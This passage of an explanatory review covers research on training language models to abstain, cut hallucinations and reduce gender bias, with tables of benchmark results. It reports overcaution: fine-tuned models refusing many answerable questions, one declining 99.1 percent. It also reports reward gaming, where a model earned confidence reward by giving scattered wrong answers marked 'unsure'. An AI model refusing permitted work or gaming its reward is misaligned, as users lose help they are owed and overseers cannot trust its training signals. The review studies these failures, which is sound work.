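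P(3) + P(4) + P(5) = 10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.317

About 32 percent of such questions are labeled "known" and 68 percent "I don't know", although the model is equally likely to get any of them right. If nothing else distinguishes the questions, the SFT loss is lowest when the model chooses at random, answering 32 percent of the time and declining otherwise.

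Other rules treat the same question very differently. The table shows how likely each one is to keep the answer:

| Rule | Right 10% of the time | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, correct (ConfQA) | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| At least three of five correct | 1% | 32% | 68% | 99% |
| At least four of five correct | under 1% | 9% | 34% | 92% |
| At least one of five correct | 41% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

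More attempts make the majority rule more reliable. With a hundred attempts, fewer than 2 percent of the questions the model gets right 40 percent of the time would be labelled known. But a question it gets right half the time would still be labelled known about half the time, however many attempts the developers run. Calling the 32 percent mislabelled also assumes that a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

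Strict requirements can also make a model decline too many questions. ConfQA tested an earlier method with the added requirement that the model be consistent in at least four of five attempts. The model's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell to 0.2 percent, but it declined 99.1 percent of the questions.

Asking a question repeatedly does not remove all the noise in measuring what a model knows. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points to lucky guesses and to answers marked wrong because of their format. A model that always guesses "Paris" for the birthplace of unfamiliar French painters will be right every time about those born there, so it will appear to know those answers perfectly.

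### Hallucinations about familiar subjects

Even with accurate labels, a model can learn to decline only if its internal state differs between what it knows and what it gets wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this difference exists for some hallucinations but not others. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete about 12,000 factual statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For the wrong completions, they then blocked the model's access to the subject's name at the point where it produces the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed.

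If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. For example, "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in the pretraining text, so the model may give Chicago as Obama's birthplace. If the change was smaller, they classed the error as unassociated, because the answer had little to do with the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still give Portland as her birthplace, but it might give the same answer for anyone. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

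Cheang and colleagues then trained two copies of the model. They taught one to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and the other to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated errors. They also trained both on 1,000 facts that the model had got right, with the answers unchanged. They tested the copies on 200 new questions of each type.

The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82 percent of new questions of that type, while the copy trained on associated errors refused only 33 percent of new associated ones. The first copy also refused 28 percent of the questions that produced associated errors and 29.5 percent of those the model had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse a question that produced an associated error, such as the one about Obama's birthplace, than a question the model could already answer.

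When the model recognises a name, it passes a lot of information about that subject to the place where it produces the answer, and its internal state there differs greatly from one subject to the next. With an unfamiliar name it passes on little, so the internal states for different unknown people stay fairly similar, and fine-tuning can attach a refusal to that shared pattern. Associated errors have no such pattern, because the model produces "Chicago" by the same process whether the question is where Obama was born or where he studied.

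Cheang and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers trained on the model's internal state to distinguish errors from correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.69 for associated ones.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises interpretability work that fits this account, describing a circuit that makes a model refuse by default and switches off when the model detects a known entity. Researchers could induce both refusals and hallucinations by intervening on the circuit. On this view, examples about obscure people and invented names help the model decline when a name is unfamiliar, but they do not help with questions about Obama, where the name is familiar and the model has the wrong fact.

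The measured benefit of refusal training therefore depends on which subjects developers test. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94 percent of all answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. A test of obscure names would show a large improvement from refusal training but contain almost none of the errors that the training fails to correct.

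The experiment tested small open models on short factual completions, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or longer answers. Cheang and colleagues suggest checking answers against outside sources, because refusal training depends on a signal that these errors lack.

### Over-abstention and attempts to reduce it

The model's refusal to answer on 29.5 percent of known facts is over-abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured the same problem in models that answer using retrieved documents. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to abstain. The training raised its correct abstention rate from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the model then attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

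The answerable questions it declined were not especially hard, since the original model got 43.2 percent of them right, only slightly below its average for all answerable questions. A 7B version showed much the same pattern. The benchmark differs from the tasks these models were trained for, so it mainly shows how badly abstention training can transfer. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

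An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found something similar for R-Tuning. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The model's accuracy fell from 68.4 to 26.3 percent on TriviaQA, which it had not trained on, and from 65.3 to 14.6 percent on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

An and Xu compare methods using a reliability score. They sort the test questions by whether the original model got them right, then compute one F1 score for answering the known questions correctly and another for declining the unknown ones. The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't get a good score by always answering or always declining. R-Tuning scored 79.0 out of 100 on ParaRel and 49.5 on TriviaQA.

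Part of this may come from the choice of training questions. An and colleagues trained the same model with R-Tuning on TriviaQA, and it scored 63.5 on SciQ, against 39.5 in An and Xu's experiment. The two experiments used different marking methods and somewhat different versions of R-Tuning, so the comparison is rough. But the gap is larger than most of the gains from the remedies below.

**Removing doubtful labels.** *Purging the Gray Zone* removes training questions that are hard to classify as known or unknown to the model. An and colleagues run the model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. They then apply the probe to the remaining training questions, keep only the quarter farthest from its boundary between known and unknown, and label those with the probe's predictions.

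With Qwen3-8B, this raised the reliability score on TriviaQA from 75.0 for R-Tuning to 77.6. Using the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2. A simpler filter, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong, gave 76.2, so nearly half the gain is possible without access to the model's internals. Being too selective lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 with only the farthest 6.25 percent of questions.

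Clean labels don't determine what the model should do with the questions left out, such as the 40-percent question, which users will still ask. The probe is also likely to have trouble with associated errors, since Cheang and colleagues found that these look much like correct answers inside the model.

An and colleagues also varied the share of known questions while keeping the training set at 20,000 examples. Accuracy and hallucination both rose as that share increased. The researchers take this to mean that this kind of fine-tuning cannot remove hallucination and over-abstention at the same time.

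An and Xu use reinforcement learning instead of fixed labels to train a model to mark when it is unsure. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A second program groups the answers by meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. When someone uses the model, "unsure" counts as declining to answer.

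This method, FiSCoRe, scored 74.3 on ParaRel, below R-Tuning, but it scored 70.8 on TriviaQA, where R-Tuning scored 49.5. Its accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 61.7 percent. It hallucinated more than a cautious SFT method because it attempted more questions.

The reward has two weaknesses. With the confidence reward alone, the model abstained from almost everything, because it could earn full marks by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure". An and Xu had to add a reward for correct answers to prevent this. The second weakness is that the model's answers can agree and still be wrong. If seven answers out of ten give Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the confidence reward favours marking Chicago as "sure". Cheang and colleagues found that methods based on consistency also had difficulty telling associated errors from correct answers.

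Other methods adjust the reward for abstention directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, which uses separate fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model's chance of being right is above r.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search the web, varies r by question. The researchers estimate the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly and set the reward for declining at roughly 1 − p, minus a penalty when the model declines too often across a batch. For the 40-percent question, answering is worth 0.4 on average and declining is worth 0.6, so the model learns to decline. A penalty of 0.25 would reduce the value of declining to 0.35, so the model would learn to answer.

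*REIN* (2026) treats abstention as unnecessary if any of the model's sampled answers to the question was correct. With five samples, it would count abstention as unnecessary 92 percent of the time on the question the model answers correctly 40 percent of the time. *REIN* would therefore usually penalise a refusal that *To Answer or to Abstain*, without its penalty, would reward. The two papers disagree about how likely an answer should be to be correct before the model gives it, and measuring the model's knowledge more accurately would not settle that.

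## Writing examples for unanswerable questions and for answers tied to a source

Some questions have no answer. A dog owner, for example, might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. "I don't know" is the right response for every model, so developers can use it as the label without measuring which questions their model can answer. They must still check that the question has no answer, which is hard if it was adapted from an olympiad problem.

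The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench*, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It covers six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer has changed since the model was trained, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intent is unclear. A model can handle one of these and fail at another. In *TIAR* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with R-Tuning had an abstention F1 score of 91.7 out of 100 on questions with unknown answers, but only 56.0 on questions with false premises.

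### Reasoning training weakens abstention

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *AbstentionBench* compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 24 percent lower on average after the reasoning training. It fell even in maths and science, where such training is meant to improve performance.

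Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so the researchers could also see at which stage the change occurred. SFT and DPO improved abstention in most situations, but SFT sharply reduced it when the context lacked a detail. The final stage, RL on problems whose answers a program can check, then reduced abstention overall. The researchers suspect that the SFT data contain few questions with missing context and that the RL reward favours definite answers. The second explanation seems likely, because a model can't earn a reward for declining if every training problem has an answer.

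Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate, but its abstention didn't improve on one set of altered maths problems and got worse on another. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them abstain much more than they should. So the models could do at least some of what was missing without further training, though the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning.

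A small Llama model graded the responses and matched human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models are also from 2024 and early 2025. Making the Llama models larger had almost no effect on abstention, but *TIAR* describes a gap between 8-billion-parameter models and later commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

### Removing the answer from a maths problem

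If RL weakens abstention because every problem has an answer, the obvious remedy is to include problems that don't. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tried this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They first confirmed that ordinary RL on maths problems weakens abstention, reducing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 30 to 8 percent on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people.

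They then built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM, from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini altered each problem in one of five ways. The instructions to o3-mini included these simple examples:

| Edit | Original problem | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | Parents pledge $10 for the first kilometre of a 5-kilometre race and double the amount for each further kilometre. How much do they give? | The length of the race is missing |
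| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many has she in all? | She has "more than 20" white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes. How many does it make in 8 hours? | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles, and Brittany gives Alex half of hers. How many has Alex? | How many has Johnson? |
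| Delete the question | Jennifer's age and her sister's are related in a certain way. How old is the sister now? | The last sentence is just "How?" |

o3-mini could choose the edit that suited the problem, or leave the problem alone if none did. It had to avoid words such as "unknown" and "missing", which would give the alteration away, and try to solve the new version itself. If it succeeded, it had to alter the problem again.

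In one competition problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out where the run starts. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer works if the run goes from 27 to 44, but erasing 21 from the numbers 18 to 52 gives the same average. A model trained with SUM found that the answer was not unique and replied "I don't know".

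Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged 86.93 percent of o3-mini's alterations correct, against 66.78 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's alterations often left the problem answerable or broke it in an obvious way. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the published examples may be answerable. It states that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and asks, "What is the previous angle?" If "previous" means the angle just mentioned, the answer is 22.5 degrees.

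#### The reward

The reward is 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem and 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one. Everything else earns 0, including a refusal of a problem that has an answer. Suppose a model cannot fully tell the two kinds apart. Let q be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p the model's chance of solving it if it does have an answer. The average rewards are then

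refusing: q
answering: (1 − q)p

If 10 percent of the problems are unanswerable and the wording doesn't reveal which ones, q is 0.1, and refusing has a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.11. If half are unanswerable, refusing has a higher expected reward unless the model is certain to solve the problem. A model that can spot the altered problems avoids this trade-off. If it can't, training on more unanswerable problems encourages it to refuse difficult solvable ones.

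Shi and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the RL problems with altered versions and compared the result with ordinary RL on four models:

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Refusals on new SUM problems | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
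| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. AMC23 is a maths competition with only 40 problems, so a fall of eight points amounts to about three problems, even though the researchers averaged eight runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost ten points but barely learned to refuse, which suggests some of these falls are noise or have a cause other than refusals. On the four larger sets of answerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most two points.

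The small model needed a larger share of altered problems. Its average refusal rate stayed around 15 percent with a 10 percent share but reached about 90 percent with a 30 percent share. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 1 percent share was too small, and raising it to 50 percent reduced average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55 to 45 percent.

#### Does the refusal carry over from maths to facts?

Shi and colleagues take the improved scores on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since the training data contained no factual questions. The transfer is striking, but there are reasons to doubt this explanation.

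Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the refusal rates only show how the model behaves when told it can refuse. ConfQA's model hallucinated far more without a similar prompt, and this model could too.

The tests of over-abstention consist almost entirely of maths problems. A model that answered maths problems and replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100 percent on SelfAware and lose no points on the other tests. Asking the model ordinary factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", would detect this.

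The 1 percent starting point is also a result of the RL. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), a later study with different prompts, found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 71.2 percent of SelfAware questions. The altered problems may therefore work largely by preserving a behaviour that RL would otherwise remove. This is still useful, and a developer who already plans to use RL can do it with little extra effort.

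### Requiring the model to name what is missing

A bare "I don't know" isn't much help to the dog's owner, who needs to hear that the dose depends on the weight. Liang and colleagues trained a small model, also called Abstain-R1, to point out this kind of missing information. They started with SFT on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 4,600 examples with reasoning and a response that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, mostly for questions from *AbstentionBench*. They then trained the model with GRPO on SUM problems, about 30 percent of them unanswerable.

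For an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. A small language model checks that identification against a reference explanation. For an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. The model also earns a reward for using the right format.

The penalty discourages refusal. Suppose the model solves half of the answerable problems, and let q be the probability that a problem is unanswerable. Under the SUM reward, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when q exceeds one third, because q is then greater than 0.5(1 − q). With the penalty, and assuming the model would identify the missing information, q must exceed 0.6.

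But this also means that on a solvable problem, an honest "I don't know" earns a lower reward than a wrong guess. The reward is designed to teach the model to recognize whether a question has an answer, but it conflicts with teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know the answer. A developer who wants both would at least have to stop penalizing refusals on problems the model usually gets wrong.

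Liang and colleagues tested several versions on Abstain-Test, which they built from the same sources as the training data:

| Version of the 3B model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
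| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Trained without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Abstain-R1 refused more unanswerable questions than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which refused 52.2 percent. It also answered more questions correctly than the original model, and the researchers conclude that it preserved performance on answerable questions. But the version trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison, because it also received the rest of the training. Abstain-R1's share of correct answers was ten points lower than that version's, and it refused about a fifth of the answerable questions, while that version refused almost none.

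Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the increase in refusals that training did. The original model therefore scored low partly because its prompt didn't show what kind of response the test required. Training increased refusals by 58.7 points on Abstain-Test, but by only 10.1 on Abstain-QA and 9.1 on SelfAware, two benchmarks from other sources. The two smaller increases are probably better estimates of the effect of training on unfamiliar questions.

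Other attempts to train abstention with RL have been less successful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found that its changes to RL did not consistently improve Qwen3-14B's results on factual questions. A separate component that selected which answers to give did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it increased the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

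### Questions about things that don't exist

Developers can also invent the subject of a question, as in phi-4's bogus trivia. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set called HypoTermInstruct from invented technical terms such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They argue that if examples depend on which facts one model lacks, the model mainly learns which questions to refuse. They hope to teach it to recognise ignorance in general by using terms that nobody has heard of.

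A term that sounds invented might already be the name of a product, so the researchers searched for each one in Google, Bing, Brave and Dolma, a large collection of training text. They also tried different word orders and hyphenation. This reduced the list from 909 terms to 676. Someone could still adopt one of the remaining names later, which would make its label false.

Each question about an invented term also mentioned a real one. Llama3.1-405B wrote the questions, and three models, including GPT-4o, wrote responses. The researchers kept a response only if it mentioned both terms, said that the invented one did not exist and did not deny that the real one did. They also included questions with only real terms as negative cases. The training set had 8,961 questions on 16 topics. The test used the same kind of question on two other topics, technology and social media, with different terms.

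The experiment had 800 training runs in 400 pairs. One run in each pair used 68,856 ordinary instruction examples. The other replaced about 13 percent of these with HypoTermInstruct, so the total was the same. The researchers repeated this with 100 random combinations of training settings for each of four models. The table gives the median change in percentage points:

| Model | Invented-term test | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
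|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

FactScore splits a longer text, here a biography, into separate claims and measures the share that are true. The gains on FactScore are under one point for every model, but they are probably real because they are consistent across hundreds of runs. Gemma's improvement of about 25 points was almost entirely limited to questions like those in its training data, and Llama hardly improved even on those.

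The researchers give an example of the behaviour carrying over. Two versions of a model wrote a biography of the singer Liam Payne, and both wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary version went on to invent an acting career, while the version trained on invented terms stopped there. The example comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in scores, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

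The effect may be small partly because the errors in biographies are mostly about real people. Invented terms are an extreme case of unfamiliar names, and in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, learning to refuse questions about unfamiliar names did little to reduce errors about familiar ones.

Over-abstention increased only slightly, with explicit refusals on questions about real terms rising by between 0.10 and 1.84 points. Responses that ignored the terms altogether became less common. The safety losses were statistically significant only for the two base models, which had not yet had any safety training. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the examples teach a model to help whenever its confidence is high, as it usually is for harmful requests. They expect later safety training to fix this, but didn't test it.

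### Answers that must stay within a document

When a model summarises a document, such as a contract, developers can check the summary against the text, but this is hard to do for thousands of long responses.

For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI used the model to check its own responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 responds to a prompt.
2. GPT-4 lists all the hallucinations in the response. If it finds none, the procedure moves on to the next prompt.
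3. GPT-4 rewrites the response without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new version. If it finds no hallucinations, the original and the rewrite become a training pair, with the rewrite marked as better. Otherwise, the process repeats up to five times.

The pairs became part of the training data for GPT-4's reward model. If a summary of the contract invents a deadline of 1 June and the rewrite removes only that deadline, the model has no other difference to learn from. A rewriter might also drop correct details to be safe, and the pair would then partly teach the model to prefer vaguer text.

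The main weakness is that the rewrite is only free of hallucinations according to GPT-4. If GPT-4 has learned that contracts of this kind always have a 30-day notice period, it may add one and then approve it, and the error will be part of the response labeled as better. OpenAI combined this procedure with other training based on responses that users had flagged as false, and doesn't report the effect of each separately. It reports that accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA rose from about 30 to 60 percent. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, with no document supplied, so it is a poor measure of whether a summary stays within its source.

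#### Swapping in the wrong passage

Many assistants search a collection of documents and answer from the passage they find. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model should respond that the passage doesn't contain the answer. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) wrote examples of this response for a system that answers questions about a Samsung television manual.

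They started with 416 questions and answers that Llama-3-8B had written from the manual and GPT-4o had corrected. They copied 100 of the questions, replaced the correct passage with a random one and had Llama-3 respond. In one example, the user asks how to select Dynamic mode, but the passage is about picture distortion in compressed video. In its response, Llama-3 apologises and says that the section contains nothing about selecting Dynamic mode. Because the response names the request, the user can see that the model understood the question and that the search failed.

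This makes the labels much more reliable than SUM's. A random section of a manual will rarely answer a question about another section, so the labels need little checking. But using random sections also makes the examples fairly easy. A real search tends to return something close to the right passage, such as instructions for selecting a different picture mode. A model trained on random passages may not learn to recognize that such a near match doesn't answer the question.

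Three people rated the responses to 100 questions, half of them from a noisy set of customer questions that the manual often couldn't answer. The untrained Llama-3 gave 75 good responses, including appropriate refusals. Training on the 416 examples raised this to 82, and adding the 100 refusals raised it to 91, compared with 88 for GPT-4o. None of the refusals was inappropriate. Lewis and colleagues report that the final model was significantly better than the untrained one, but that comparison includes the effect of all the training. The refusal examples account for at most the last nine points, and hallucinations fell only from seven to six. Most of the improvement came from a drop in other kinds of error and a rise in appropriate refusals from 26 to 31.

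### A synthetic task that a program can check

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynTra, a different way to reduce the work of checking for hallucinations. SynTra trains a model on an artificial task in which a simple program can detect every hallucination, in the hope that the model will also hallucinate less when it summarises real documents.

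Jones and colleagues gave models a list of random names and asked for, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The two models they tested, Orca and Vicuna, kept to the names on the list less than 17 percent of the time. The researchers had first tried having models reverse sentences or interleave the words of two sentences. The models did badly, but their mistakes weren't hallucinations, so practising those tasks would not have addressed hallucination.

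The researchers generated 100,000 examples and compared two ways of training on them. One was to fine-tune all of the model's parameters. The other was to leave the model unchanged and add a trainable sequence of numbers to its system message. This works like an instruction, except that it doesn't have to correspond to any words. They also trained some versions on 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts, called reference data, to keep the responses close to those of the original model. The total loss was then

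L = 0.5 × L(names) + 0.5 × L(reference)

where the first term falls as the model gets the lists right and the second rises as its other responses change.

They tested the models on answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 counted a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the source. These are the average hallucination rates over the three tasks:

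| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Whole model, names only | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Whole model, names and reference data | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message, names only | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message, names and reference data | 18.3% | 33.4% |

Fine-tuning the whole model gave the best results on the names task, but it made Orca hallucinate more on real documents, with or without the reference data. Vicuna became much worse when trained only on the names task. A developer who looked only at the names task would have chosen the wrong method.

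Jones and colleagues found one likely cause. The correct answers in the names task never contain line breaks, so a model can learn to avoid them as if they were part of the mistake. When such a model starts a list in a real summary, it may write "The items are:" and stop. The reference data, which contain good responses with line breaks, restored much of their use. Other accidental features of the names task may have had similar effects, but line breaks were easy to count.

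A model can also reduce hallucination by writing less. The researchers counted the medical terms in the clinical reports that appeared in the conversation (supported) and those that didn't (unsupported). With the trained system message and reference data, Orca's unsupported terms fell by 19.2 percent and its supported terms by only 1.4 percent, so it became more accurate without leaving much out. Vicuna lost 32.3 percent of its unsupported terms but also 14.8 percent of its supported ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Vicuna on names alone, the average number of supported terms in a report fell from 17.6 to 0.2. GPT-4 still found hallucinations in 66.3 percent of these reports, though they had almost no medical content left.

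## Rewriting text to reduce social bias

A model that nearly always writes "she" when the subject is a nurse has usually learned to do so from its training text. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with a group marker changed, such as a pronoun or a name. The label for each copy depends on the developers' judgement that the marker should make no difference, whereas the labels for obscure birthdays depended on what one model had learned. For some sentences, the developers' judgement is wrong.

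### Making a swapped pair

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defined the method, and later work refined it. Done carefully, it has five steps:

1. List pairs of markers. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) includes father and mother, landlord and landlady, and poet and poetess.
2. Replace every listed word in a text with its partner.
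3. Repair the grammar and the names. "Her" can become "his" or "him", so the program has to know which part of speech it is.
4. Discard any copy that the swap has made false.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together. If an example has a label, the copy keeps it.

A good pair is "Mark told the nurse that she had saved his life" and "Maria told the nurse that he had saved her life". Either could be true, and nothing else in the sentence has to change.

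Suppose a corpus refers to nurses as "she" 900 times and "he" 100 times. The training loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90 percent. Adding a copy of each text with the genders swapped brings the corpus to 1,000 of each, and the loss is then lowest at 50 percent. A model trained on the copies alone would favour "he" by nine to one. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that adding copies roughly doubles the training data. *It's All in the Name* (2019) avoids this by replacing randomly chosen texts with their swapped versions.

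Swapping gendered words can also make a true sentence false. One example is "In 1918, Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, and to nearly all men over 21." In the swapped copy, the vote goes to men over 30 who met the qualification and to nearly all women over 21. The copy is grammatical, but both halves are false. Training on both versions pulls the model towards 50 percent here as well, so it assigns less probability to a fact it previously got right.

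Word lists also cause smaller errors. The 2024 list pairs "manager" with "manageress", so swapping pronouns as well turns "The manager said she was late" into "The manageress said he was late".

Names need more care than nouns because they have no natural counterparts. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that early methods could not swap names, which could make a sentence wrong. For example, "Maria lost her keys" would become "Maria lost his keys". *It's All in the Name* pairs the 2,500 most frequent American names of each gender, matched by frequency and by how strongly they indicate gender. If a program instead replaced a common male name with a rare female one, the rare name would appear mostly in sentences originally about men, and the model could learn it as another male name.

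Swapping can only rebalance text that already exists. In the emergency-call example, it would give women the men's symptoms, so developers have to add new cases instead.

### The context-aware version

Swapped sentences can sound unnatural, and training on them can make a model worse at language in general. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-CDA, a method meant to prevent this. It swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rephrase each swapped copy with more context.

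They also filter the copies by semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain the model being debiased is about a text's meaning. They sample several rephrasings, group those that imply each other, and calculate how the probability is spread over the groups. They discard the 30 percent of copies with the highest entropy and fine-tune the model on the rest.

One of their tests, StereoSet, gives two scores. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage on which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

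| Method | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| Plain swapping | 58.6 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain swapping is that it does less damage to a model's language ability. Plain swapping lowered BERT's score for this by more than 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by about one. Context-CDA moved BERT's stereotype score only about a fifth of the way from its original value to 50, and GPT-2's only about half. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT for other tasks and compared its results for men and women, Context-CDA beat plain swapping on one task and roughly tied on two.

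The stereotype score is misleading by itself. An older method, INLP, got BERT to 49.2, which looks almost perfect, but its language score was 50.3. A model that chose at random would score about 50 on both. StereoSet therefore also has a combined score:

combined = language × min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

Applied to BERT, Context-CDA scored 66.5, compared with 64.0 for the original model and 56.7 for plain swapping. SelfDebias, which changes how the model chooses words and needs no new training data, scored 68.5.

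Parihar and colleagues chose the 30 percent threshold by comparing results on the same benchmarks they report, so the scores probably make the method look slightly better than it is. They tested five models, the most recent being Llama-3.2-1B, and larger models may respond differently.

Context-CDA also has no step for discarding false swaps, though Parihar and colleagues suggest adding a fact-checker. This matters for news commentary, which contains many claims about real politicians. The entropy filter removes copies that are unclear to the small model, so it can miss false sentences that are clear. Llama may also add its own stereotypes along with the context, and such biases can grow over generations of synthetic data.

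### Debiased word vectors

Scores like these depend on a particular definition of bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much such a definition can miss. They studied word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language programs used to represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Researchers had been measuring the gender bias of a word w by

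bias(w) = w · (he − she)

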